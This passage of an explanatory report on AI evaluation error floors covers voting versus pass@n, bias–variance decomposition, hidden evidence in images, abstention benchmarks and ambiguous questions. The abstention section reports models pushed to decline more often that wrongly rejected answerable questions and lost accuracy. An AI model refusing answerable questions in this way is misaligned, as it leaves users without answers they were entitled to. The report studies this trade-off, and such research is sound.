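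The gap was smaller in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), which compared ways of combining 16 answers to each of 8,099 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test, leaving out the trivial questions. The majority vote scored about 6 points below pass@16, and the best unsupervised method closed 38% of that gap. This method corrected the vote on 366 questions but got 185 wrong that the vote had right. Some of the remaining gap is probably lucky guesses, which no method could identify.

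The model's own confidence has proved a poor scorer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by signals such as the probability of the answer or the length of the reasoning, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

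### Plateaus measured on real models

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between pass@n and the vote on two sets of published logs. The first, from Brown and colleagues, has 10,000 draws per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 77% of single draws, the vote levelled off at 87%, and pass@10,000 was 100%. Bay and Yearick report no vote for MATH, a set of harder competition problems, because the program that extracted answers couldn't read the mathematical expressions.

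The second set is the log mentioned earlier, with 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 MATH problems. The vote reached 45% by about 64 draws and hardly moved afterwards, while pass@256 reached 88%. The vote settled early because the model kept giving the same few answers. Bay and Yearick count these as 1/Σp(y)², where p(y) is the share of draws that gave answer y. If a model splits its draws equally among k answers, this equals k. The median over the 500 problems was about 13.

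| Benchmark and model | One draw right | Vote | Pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 100% (n = 10,000) |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | 100% (n = 10,000) |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 27% | 45% | 88% (n = 256) |

All three models date from 2024, and two are small. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement, with hundreds of draws per question, on a model released in 2026. The evidence on more recent models comes from votes over far fewer draws.

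*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models from 2025 on 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test, comparing the first of five answers with a vote over all five. Voting raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0% for GPT-5, from 97.1% to 98.0% for Claude Opus 4 and from 97.6% to 98.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This removed a substantial share of the failures, although the paper calls the gains negligible. GPT-5 went from 28 failures to 10, Claude from 30 to 21 and Gemini from 25 to 14. On the questions a model still missed, it typically gave the same wrong option all five times, so a vote over more answers would probably have changed little.

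Voting can also make recent models less accurate. Yu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the vote's accuracy fell once the number of samples went above 15. The whole fall came from one problem, where the model gave the wrong answer 2 more often than the right answer 4. Three problems with five trials each are too few to estimate a rate, but the theory predicts this fall when the most common answer is wrong.

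On a test of questions about videos, *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 77.4% for a vote over three Gemini runs and 78.5% for a single call. The difference is small, but the vote took three times as many calls and did not improve accuracy. The runs often shared a mistake, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

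Averages also don't show how many questions voting harms. Althoubi's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of a set of graduate-level science questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another. The models were already wrong more often than right on these questions, so voting mostly made likely failures more certain.

### Dividing a failure rate into three parts

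With the plateau and the floor defined, any failure rate splits into three parts:

failure rate at n = (failure rate at n − plateau) + (plateau − floor) + floor.

More samples would remove the first part of the error, with the rule for choosing the output unchanged. Removing the second part would take a better model or a better rule. No system could remove the third part.

In the invented example, the assistant starts with 240 expected failures in 1,000. With unlimited voting, the scattered errors in Group A disappear, which removes 70 failures. In Group B, the dominant wrong answer now wins every time, so failures rise from 105 to all 150. Group C remains a coin toss with 50 failures, and Group D keeps its 15. The plateau is therefore 215 failures, or 21.5%. In percentage points,

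24.0 = 2.5 + 15.0 + 6.5.

Voting removes 7 points of failures but adds 4.5 points of new ones, for a net reduction of 2.5 points. If the firm running the assistant voted only on Group A, it would have 170 failures and avoid the 45 new ones. But the firm can't tell which group a question belongs to, and in Group B the wrong answers agree with each other about as much as right answers do on a moderately hard question.

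The first part can also be negative. Suppose that ties break at random and that wrong answers never coincide, except for the dominant one in Group B. The failure rate under voting is then:

| Draws per question | Failure rate | Rate minus plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | +2.5 points |
| 3 | 19.0% | −2.5 points |
| 4 | 17.8% | −3.7 points |
| 5 | 18.1% | −3.4 points |
| 7 | 18.6% | −2.9 points |
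| No limit | 21.5% | 0 |

Four draws are enough to fix nearly everything in Group A, but few enough that the wrong answer in Group B still loses sometimes. The firm should therefore stop at four. If it had compared one draw only with a very long vote, it would have concluded that voting adds 2.5 points, when a short vote adds 6.2.

The second part depends as much on how the system chooses its output as on the model. In Group B, 30% of the draws are right, so the same model could do much better with a good checker. If a checker identified the right answer on 120 of those 150 questions and on all of Group A, the plateau would be 95 failures. A perfect checker would lower it to the floor of 65 without any change to the model. The claim that the Group B failures require a better model therefore applies only to a particular way of choosing among the samples.

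With enough draws, pass@n finds the right answer to every question except the 15 in Group D whose askers meant the reading that the model never gives. Its failure rate therefore tends to 1.5%, well below the 6.5% floor for single answers. No system could achieve that rate with single answers, because only the answer key shows which sample has the covered digit right. Evaluators therefore can't use a pass@n failure rate below the single-answer floor as evidence that the floor estimate is too high or that the pass@n rate is wrong.

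On a real test, evaluators can directly observe how much error repeated sampling removes, but not how the rest divides into systematic mistakes and the test's floor. In the GSM8K logs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has a failure rate of 23% for one draw, and voting removes 10 points of that. The other 13 points combine the model's systematic mistakes with whatever floor the test has. A better model's lower failure rate on the same questions would show that some of those 13 points are reducible, but it wouldn't locate the floor.

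### Bias and variance

Statisticians have long separated stable errors from unstable ones by dividing a predictor's error into *bias* (the error of its average prediction), *variance* (the scatter of individual predictions around that average) and irreducible noise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this to language models to find out whether capable systems fail consistently or erratically. They measured variance by sampling repeatedly from each fixed model, rather than by training a model several times as in textbook accounts. Voting exploits this same variation between samples.

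Their main measure is for models that give a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. Let f be the probabilities from one run and y the correct answer, written as a distribution with probability 1 on the right option. The error is the average of ln(1/f(correct)) over runs. It splits exactly into

error = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)].

Here D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The central prediction f̄ is the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

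Suppose a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in another. The errors are 0.105 and 0.693, and average 0.399. The central prediction gives the right option 0.75, so the bias is ln(1/0.75) = 0.288. The variance is the remaining 0.112, or 28% of the average error. Hägele and colleagues call this share *error-incoherence*. For a whole test, they divide the total variance by the total error.

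The study used at least 30 samples per question. On the multiple-choice benchmarks GPQA and MMLU, these came from three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The study also tested models on software bugs and on questions about their attitudes to matters such as being shut down. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

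In the version of the decomposition for right-or-wrong answers, the bias on each question is 0 if the modal answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the average bias over a test is the error rate at which plurality voting levels off. Variance causes errors on questions where the modal answer is right, but it is the only source of correct answers where the modal answer is wrong. Hägele and colleagues didn't compute a variance share for this version because the bias and variance terms don't simply add up across questions.

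That difference explains why averaging can look better on one measure than on another. Hägele and colleagues took 320 samples from o4-mini on each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to 1 divided by the group size, and the bias stayed the same. They measured error with the *Brier score*, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Averaging cannot raise this error. But on a Group B question, using the long-run average instead of single draws lowers the Brier error from 1.40 to about 0.85, while returning the most common answer raises the failure rate from 70% to 100%. The averaged probabilities are closer to the truth, but the wrong answer still has the highest probability.

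Hägele and colleagues set the irreducible noise to zero, which they say was for simplicity. Their bias and variance therefore include any failures caused by the question or the answer key. The model answers each question in Group D the same way every time, so the decomposition would count all 15 failures there as bias. It would also count a consistently correct answer as bias if the answer key were wrong.

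In group C, the model picks each digit half the time, so its Brier error is half bias and half variance. An ideal system would report a probability of 0.5 for each digit on every run. It would have no variance, so its entire error would count as bias, even though no system could do better with that photograph. High bias on an ambiguous test can therefore come from an ideal model.

Critics have objected mainly to the paper's wider conclusions. The blogger RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the paper and its publicity blurred a technical definition of incoherence with the everyday one. In a comment on that post, a co-author of the paper agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The technical definition is the useful one for dividing up a failure rate, but it doesn't measure how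 large the error is. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, almost all of its error is variance, but it has very little error of either kind. Asked about such a model, Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, replied that this would be a much better position to be in.

### What longer reasoning changes

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiment on reasoning length doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. One difficulty is that models reason for longer on harder questions, as Hägele and colleagues point out. They also ran a comparison that avoids this problem by splitting each question's samples at their median length. The longer half had a much higher variance share but about the same accuracy. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes the variation. A mistake during a run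 may both make the run longer and lead to an unusual answer.

Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Raising the budget therefore tends to make errors a little more stable, even though a long answer at a given budget is a sign of unstable errors.

Althoubi isolated the effect of reasoning more cleanly by testing the same two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, with written reasoning switched on and off. He drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, he computed the chance that two wrong answers picked at random were identical. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. On MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

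More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer questions for the vote to get wrong. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. In a comparison of all eight models on MATH-500, voting over eight answers instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had much less room to improve, and voting removed about a quarter of the failures in both groups.

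Longer reasoning therefore mainly narrows the gap between the plateau and the floor. It changes which answer is most common, which more votes from the same distribution cannot do. But when Yu and colleagues raised the limit on Gemini's reasoning from about 1,000 tokens to 32,000, accuracy on the three olympiad problems improved at first and then levelled off. No amount of reasoning can lower the floor. In Group C, the thumb covers the digit in the photograph, so the model cannot read it however long it reasons.

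## Hidden and missing evidence in images and other inputs

When part of a photograph is covered, the answer can sometimes still be inferred. How much the covering adds to irreducible error depends on what the rest of the input implies about the covered part. Evidence can be hidden but inferable, hidden and only partly inferable, or absent altogether, and these cases look alike in a log of failures.

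Suppose a thumb covers the total on a receipt, but every item price and the tax are visible. Adding them gives the total, so the right answer has a probability close to 1 and the thumb adds almost nothing to the Bayes error. If a model gets the total wrong, the error is reducible.

A half-covered digit like those in Group C can be only partly inferred from its visible strokes. The lowest possible error rate in Group C is 50% only because 3 and 8 are equally common there. If 70% of the documents with those visible strokes had an 8, a system that always answered 8 would be wrong 30% of the time.

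Evidence is missing when a photograph of a receipt cuts off the total and shows too few of the items to calculate it. A model can then only guess from general knowledge of what such purchases cost. If no amount has a probability above 1%, every system will get the total wrong at least 99% of the time.

Partly inferable and absent evidence differ in degree, since even a blind guess is sometimes right. In practice, knowing that a digit is 3 or 8 narrows a total to two amounts, while a guess at a number outside the picture is worthless. Because some hidden answers are fully inferable, an evaluator can't treat every failure on a covered photograph as irreducible.

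### Counting objects behind a box

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) is a test in which the hidden evidence can be inferred. It has 924 photographs of objects in regular arrangements, such as cans in a grid, and 1,250 computer-drawn images of 5 to 15 dots or squares. Each image comes in two versions, with and without a black box over some of the objects. The model is prompted to give the total number of objects, assuming that the pattern continues behind the box. On average, a photograph contains 61 objects, 14 of them behind the box.

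The team placed the boxes on the photographs by hand, leaving enough of each pattern visible to infer how it continues. They also excluded irregular arrangements, such as random piles of coins, because it is hard to tell whether the area behind a box holds as many coins as the rest of the pile or none.

They measured error as a percentage deviation, 100 × |true count − answer| / (true count + answer), averaged over the images. For example, GPT-4o took a tray of 20 bread rolls for a four-by-four grid and answered 16, a deviation of 4/36, or 11.1%. A response without a number counted as 100%. The four models, all from 2024, had these average deviations:

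| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, box | Drawings, no box | Drawings, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| Average | 21.1% | 27.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

Three students who had never seen the task counted the objects in 100 boxed images of each kind. Their average deviation was 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the drawings, compared with 26.8% and 15.0% for the models on the same images.

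On the drawings, the box added 4.9 points to the models' average deviation. The students' entire deviation with the box in place was only 0.9 points, so the box can't have raised the lowest achievable deviation by more than about 0.9 points. At least 4 of the 4.9 added points are therefore reducible.

The same subtraction gives a weaker result for the photographs. The box added 6.3 points and the students were off by 3.8, so at least 2.5 of the added points are reducible. The true share is probably much larger, because some of the students' error must be miscounting in crowded pictures. They didn't count the versions without a box, so the study can't separate miscounting from error caused by the box. Photographs may also have a small irreducible error, since a real tray can have an empty slot behind the box.

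Pothiraj and colleagues also gave three of the models a text list of the visible objects' positions. A careful observer could read these positions off the picture, so the list adds no evidence about what is behind the box. Yet the average deviation on boxed photographs fell from 25.7% to 17.3%, and all of the error removed must have been reducible. When the list also included the hidden objects, the average fell to 10.0%, but this list reveals what the box covers, so the further improvement isn't evidence about the irreducible error.

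Better software can also reduce the error without changing the picture. CountGD, a specialised counting program, counts only visible objects. On 149 of the photographs, its deviation was 3.2% without the box and 10.3% with it. In *Beyond Visible Evidence*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025) added a component that uses the visible surroundings to reconstruct the internal features CountGD would have computed for the covered area. They trained it on pairs of covered and uncovered pictures. On CAPTURE's photographs, the extended program's average miscount was 28.5% smaller than CountGD's.

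The extended program also had a 20.3% smaller average miscount on the test images of a broader collection, which isn't restricted to regular patterns. In an irregular scene, the visible part makes some hidden counts more likely than others but doesn't determine the exact number. A program that counts only the visible objects ignores that information, so its error can be far above the floor even when the floor isn't zero.

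### Human performance as a bound on the floor

No system that answers from the same input, including a person, can fail less often than the floor. A person's failure rate is therefore an upper bound on the floor, apart from sampling error.

*CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) used people in this way. Its 2,600 computer-generated videos each show 5 to 50 cubes or spheres of one colour while the camera turns. The models receive ten frames from each video. In 83% of the videos, at least one object leaves the view at some point, so a model has to combine frames without missing objects or counting any twice. The best of 16 models, Gemini-3.1-pro, gave the exact count for 27.6% of the videos. It and GPT-5.4 were the newest models in the study, and both now have successors.

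A score that low could mean that the models count badly or that ten frames don't show enough to determine the count. To find out which, Chapus and colleagues showed 20 volunteers the same ten frames from 104 of the videos. The volunteers gave the exact count 90.8% of the time on average, with individual scores from 71.2% to 100%. For every video, their most common answer was correct. The best models reached 26.9% on this subset.

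The frames therefore contained enough evidence in every video the volunteers saw. A perfect score on 104 videos is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 2.8% on the whole test, so the irreducible error is probably no higher than that. The best models failed on about 73% of the videos, and nearly all of that error is reducible.

The volunteers could take as long as they liked and step back and forth between frames. Chapus and colleagues point out that this makes the comparison with the models unequal in effort. It doesn't weaken the bound, because the definition of the floor puts no limit on effort. The bound would fail if the volunteers had seen more than the models did. For example, if they had watched the full 150-frame clips, their success wouldn't have shown that ten frames were enough.

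Voting wouldn't necessarily help with this error, even though it is reducible. LLaVA-Video-7B, one of the better models, gave one of five numbers (10, 12, 20, 30 or 50) 80% of the time. It never answered 40, although 100 of the videos showed 40 objects. Chapus and colleagues tried three wordings of the question on this model and two others, and eight of the 26 possible counts stayed at zero accuracy throughout.

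The error floor can be lower than the human error rate, because people overlook things that are in plain view. For videos with 50 objects, individual volunteers were wrong 26% of the time, but the group's most common answer was always right. An evaluator who took the average error of a few people as the floor would have put it at about 9%, although it is probably close to zero.

People can also share a mistake, so agreement on a wrong answer doesn't prove that the error is irreducible either. In *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties*, Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues (2025) asked two people 90 counting questions about 30 images. The two people averaged 74%, while the best of 12 models scored 40% on the full set of 1,080 questions. The team then examined 25 questions that both the best model and at least one of the people got wrong. In one picture of turtles on a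 log, the model and the human judges all missed a turtle that was partly under water. The error was reducible because the turtle was visible in the image.

But for 16 of those 25 questions, the human error came from unclear wording, such as whether an object made half of wood and half of metal counts as metal. Questions with several readings can have irreducible error. A human failure rate combines such cases with oversights and doesn't show how many of each there are.

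### Whether models notice that evidence is missing

If the input doesn't contain the answer to a question, the most useful output is often a statement that the answer is missing. Three studies from 2026 measured how often models that take images and text decline to answer such questions.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) introduced MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions about exam problems and long documents. They made nearly half the questions unanswerable by altering the evidence or the question, for example by masking the relevant part of a diagram or hiding a page. They asked the questions once with a standard prompt, which left models free to abstain, and once with a strong warning about the consequences of a wrong answer.

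Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three open models 900 questions that people can't answer from the accompanying image. They compared the question alone with the same question preceded by an instruction to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, used unedited photographs. Their benchmark, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable, and they tested models on 300 of these. They first had each model answer directly, then asked it only whether the question was answerable.

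| Study and models | Declined, plain question | Declined, with prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Madhusudhan and colleagues, exam problems: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% |
| Same problems: GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% |
| Long documents: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| Same documents: GPT-5 | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| Suresh and colleagues: InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% |
| Same questions: InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% |
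| Same questions: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% |
| He and Chen: eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% |
| Same questions: three closed models, average | 16.3% | 94.9% |

Without prompting, every model answered most of the questions it should have declined. The large effect of prompting suggests that the models often had the information needed to decline and didn't use it. He and Chen found more direct evidence of this in the models' internal activations. They computed a score from one small open model's activations just before the model began a direct answer. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the score ranked the pair correctly about 90% of the time. They suspect that ordinary training, which mostly rewards answering, keeps this signal from affecting the output.

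They then trained the model to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining before it wrote anything else. Its share of correct choices on their own test rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. Most of that gain didn't carry over to TUBench, an older benchmark with different kinds of images, where the share rose from 53.3% to 56.8%.

Getting models to decline more often also has side effects. When He and Chen asked the closed models whether each question was answerable, the models wrongly rejected 32% of the answerable ones. Madhusudhan and colleagues added a second call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to verify each answer. The system then declined 82.9% of the unanswerable exam problems, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. After Suresh and colleagues trained models further on examples of refusals, the smallest model's refusal rate on plain questions rose from 13.9% to 87.7%,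 but as many as 31% of its responses combined a refusal with an attempt to answer.

Models decline to answer much more often for some kinds of missing evidence than for others. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence Madhusudhan and colleagues had removed, but only 26.2% of the exam problems with a masked or cropped image. They conclude that models abstain when the gap is explicit and try to reconstruct the answer when part of the evidence survives. Reconstruction helps on CAPTURE, where the visible part implies the rest. To do well on both tests, a model has to determine whether the surviving evidence is enough.

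Some benchmarks make this look easier than it is. He and Chen trained a simple classifier to predict, from the image alone, whether TUBench's questions about tables were answerable. It was right 99.7% of the time because the benchmark's makers had blanked out cells in the unanswerable tables. On VAD-R, the same kind of classifier did no better than chance. The questions that Suresh and colleagues used have another weakness. About a third are subjective or philosophical, so another photograph wouldn't settle them.

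Refusal rates don't measure the floor. Madhusudhan and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if the evidence supports several answers equally well. By that definition the half-covered digit is unanswerable, although a guess would be right half the time. To calculate a floor, an evaluator needs the probability that the best guess is right, not just a label of whether the question is answerable.

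### More samples and more views

When a thumb covers a digit in a photograph, drawing more samples adds no evidence about the digit, because the model computes every sample from the same photograph. If 1,000 samples split evenly between 3 and 8, they show only how the model divides its probability between the two.

Disagreement among samples was a poor signal of missing evidence on MM-AQA. Madhusudhan and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted the result as an abstention whenever no answer had a majority. This rule caught only 17.3% of the unanswerable exam problems and scored below random abstention on their overall measure. The model often repeated the same unsupported answer across samples.

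A second photograph can change the probabilities because what it shows depends on the document itself. Suppose a photograph from another angle shows a trace of ink on the left of the digit for 80% of 8s, and a shadow produces a similar trace for 10% of 3s. The best rule is to answer 8 if there is a trace and 3 if there isn't. This rule fails on 20% of the 8s and 10% of the 3s, or 15% overall, so the expected number of failures in Group C drops from 50 to 15.

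With three such photographs, the best rule is to answer 8 if at least two show the trace. This rule fails 6.6% of the time, and more photographs would bring the rate towards zero. The calculation assumes that errors are independent between photographs. If the thumb and the camera stay in the same place, extra photographs help little more than extra samples.

The frames in CountVideoBench also show one scene from different views. An object outside one frame may appear in the next, so a count that is uncertain from a single frame can be determined from ten.

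An image generator can produce a picture that looks like a second view of a scene but contains no new observation of it. Pothiraj and colleagues had such a generator fill in the area behind each black box and gave the completed picture to the models. The average deviation fell slightly, from 25.7% to 23.2%, while GPT-4o's rose from 14.8% to 15.9%. The completed picture can help a model that is bad at continuing patterns, but the generator works only from the visible part of the picture and what it learned in training, so its output can't show whether a particular tray had an empty slot behind the box.

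Higher resolution adds evidence if the smaller image had lost it. Suppose the original file of a receipt shows a small digit clearly, but the system shrinks the image before passing it to the model, so that 3 and 8 look the same. The resulting failures are irreducible for any model that receives only the small image, but a system that can go back to the original file can reduce them.

A crop tool lets the model request one region of the original image at full size. The tool has to crop the original because enlarging the shrunken copy doesn't restore lost detail, though it may make the remaining detail easier for the model to use. Cropping can't reveal the digits in Group C, because the thumb covers them in the original file too, so someone has to take another photograph.

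## Ambiguous and underspecified questions

A question can stay open even when nothing in the photograph is hidden, as in Group D of the invented example.

### Four kinds of question without a single answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers 20 datasets with questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, and sorts these questions into six categories by the reason. Two categories depend on the state of knowledge: questions nobody can answer yet, and questions whose answer has changed since the model's training. The other four depend on the question itself or the context supplied with it.

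Some questions have several readings. For example, "How much was the bill?" can mean the amount before the tip or after it. A correct response asks which one is meant, or gives both amounts and labels them.

Some questions leave out a premise needed to answer them. Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A correct response asks for the weight or gives the rule, 5 mg times the weight in kilograms. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a question as missing a premise if it has exactly one valid answer with that premise but either none or several without it.

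A question can rest on a false premise, as when someone asks what the dessert cost and the receipt lists no dessert. A correct response points this out. A bare refusal is less useful, and some graders mark it wrong. *Soohak* (2026), a collection of research-level maths problems, includes some that its makers had rejected as faulty. A correct response to these has to say that the problem is ill-posed as written, and a refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics counts as wrong.

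The answer to "Which of the two wines on this bill is better?" depends on the drinker's taste. A correct response explains that and describes how the wines differ, or gives an opinion and labels it as one.

The floor again depends on which responses the grader accepts. If the grader requires a dose in milligrams and no dose has a probability above 5%, every system fails at least 95% of the time. If the grader also accepts the rule, the floor is zero. A system asked about the missing dessert always fails if it must name a price, but it can avoid failing if it may correct the asker. If 60% of askers prefer the first wine and the grader goes by each asker's own preference, the floor for a single answer is 40%.

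### A worst-case floor when nobody knows the intended reading

The Bayes error for Group D is 30% because 70% of askers mean the first reading. Often nobody knows this percentage, but *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) derives an error floor without it. The title is short for Natural Language PAC, where PAC refers to "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

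Suppose a firm wants to train a filter for user comments. To create the training data, it has a language model label thousands of comments with the instruction "label the comment toxic or safe". The instruction doesn't mention sarcasm. Anahtarci gives the example "That was a brilliant move, genius", which is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do.

The derivation starts from a fixed model, a fixed prompt and a threshold τ below 0.5. A label y is *admissible* for an input x if the model gives it a probability of at least τ:

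A(x) = {y : π(y | x) ≥ τ}.

Here, whether a label is "admissible" depends on the model's probabilities, whereas elsewhere in this report an admissible answer is one that the scoring rule accepts. With τ = 0.2, a comment that the model rates 70% toxic and 30% safe has two admissible labels, and a comment rated 95% toxic has one.

The *overlap mass* D* is the share of inputs with at least two admissible labels:

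D* = P(|A(X)| ≥ 2).

The next assumption is that the supervision is *target-blind*, meaning the labels follow the same distribution whichever reading the firm intended. This holds here because the labelling model is given only the written instruction. Extra labels give the filter more precise information about how the model labels comments, but none about what the firm meant.

Now take two possible targets. Let f₁ give every input its most probable admissible label. Let f₂ give the second most probable one where there are two, and agree with f₁ everywhere else. The two targets differ on exactly a share D* of the inputs. On each of those inputs, any filter h can match at most one of them, so

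err(h, f₁) + err(h, f₂) ≥ D*,

where err(h, f) is the share of inputs on which h and f give different labels. Because the training data look the same under both targets, the learner ends up with the same filter, or the same random choice of filters, in both cases. Its two expected errors therefore add up to at least D*, and the larger of them is at least D*/2. The number of training labels appears nowhere in the argument, so the bound is the same for ten labels as for a million.

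No stronger bound is possible for these two targets, because a learner that ignores its data and tosses a coin between f₁ and f₂ has an expected error of exactly D*/2 against either one. When an input has k admissible labels, a learner minimizes its worst-case error by choosing among them uniformly at random, which gives an error probability of 1 − 1/k. The lowest achievable worst-case error over all admissible targets is the average of 1 − 1/k over the inputs. This equals D*/2 if no input has more than two admissible labels and exceeds it otherwise.

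Suppose a labelling model gives the two readings of each Group D question probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and assigns only one admissible answer to every other question. The overlap mass is then 0.05, and the floor is 0.05/2 = 2.5%, or 25 failures in 1,000 questions. The Bayes error for the same 50 Group D questions is 15 failures, or 1.5% of the 1,000.

Both figures are right, but they assume different things about the mix of askers. A system that always picks the first reading has 15 failures if 70% of askers mean it, none if everyone does, and 50 if nobody does. A system that picks by coin toss averages 25 failures in all three cases. If a share p of askers mean the first reading, the Bayes error is 50 × min(p, 1 − p) failures, which is highest, at 25, when p is one half. The half-overlap bound is therefore the Bayes error for the worst-case mix of askers. A firm that knows its users split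 70 to 30 should use the lower figure, 15, and Anahtarci notes that when the weights of the readings are known, the right measure is an average instead of a worst case.

### Whose ambiguity the overlap measures

An auditor can estimate D* as the fraction of unlabelled inputs that have two or more admissible labels. With N inputs, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Subtracting this margin from the estimate and halving the result gives a certified floor.

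Anahtarci audited Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, on 100 inputs with δ = 0.10, which gives a margin of 0.122. With one wording of the comment-moderation prompt and a threshold of τ = 0.2, 29% of the inputs had two admissible labels, so the certified floor was (0.29 − 0.122)/2 = 8.4%. The floor stayed positive at every tested threshold up to 0.3. Two control tasks with exact rules had the expected floor of zero. But a paraphrase of the moderation prompt also had a floor of zero, because it led the model to put nearly all its probability on one label.

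The paraphrase changed the model's distribution over labels, which is all the overlap measures. It didn't make sarcasm any clearer to a person. Anahtarci states that the certificate applies to one model, prompt, threshold and set of inputs, and that a zero doesn't show that a task is unambiguous. In a further test with two written-out readings of the moderation instruction, the resulting labels might have fallen outside the model's admissible sets on up to 49% of inputs, which was too many to extend the certificate to those readings.

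The two kinds of ambiguity can differ widely, as they do for the invented assistant. An audit with τ = 0.2 would find one admissible answer to each question in Group D, because the assistant always gives the first reading. It would find two in Group C, where digits are covered, and two in Group B, where the assistant's fault splits its answers 60 to 30. The overlap mass would be 0.25 and the worst-case floor 12.5%, nearly twice the true Bayes error of 6.5%. The truly ambiguous questions would add nothing to either figure. The theorem still holds, because someone who learned only from this assistant's answers couldn't tell which of its two answers in Group B was right. But the floor applies only to learning from those answers alone, and a second labeller without the fault would remove much of it.

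The audit also requires access to the model's probabilities. Anahtarci estimates that an auditor who can only sample answers would need roughly 877 samples per input for a positive certificate.

### A floor from tasks that the prompt does not identify

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, arrive at an error floor differently, by treating the prompt as a channel that carries limited information about what the user wants.

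In their introductory example, a patient's pain has a true severity anywhere between 0 and 1, and the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. All severities within a band of width 0.1 produce the same report, although each calls for a slightly different treatment. A system can do no better than aim for the middle of the band. This leaves an average squared error of 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, which a finer pain scale would reduce but a better model would not.

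Their theorem covers K distinct tasks that are equally likely and together make up a share α of what users ask for. After any rewriting or filtering, the prompt conveys at most B nats of information about which task the user has in mind. The tasks differ enough that any single output distribution serving two of them has an average loss of at least δ. The user's expected loss is then at least

αδ × [1 − (B + ln 2)/ln K],

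or zero if the bracket is negative. The proof uses Fano's inequality, as in the earlier bounds on guessing. If a user might want any of 16 tasks, identifying one takes 4 bits. If the prompt conveys only 2 bits, the bracket is 1 − (2 + 1)/4 = 0.25, and the floor is a quarter of αδ.

The loss here is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, not a failure rate. The bound is also loose when there are few tasks. With two readings, K = 2 and the bracket is never positive, so the theorem gives no floor for Group D, even though the Bayes error there is 30%. The theorem is most useful for explaining what would help. A larger model leaves B unchanged, and so does a longer prompt unless the added words narrow down the task. Mguni and colleagues suggest richer inputs, such as images, and interaction with the user.

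### Missing premises and longer reasoning

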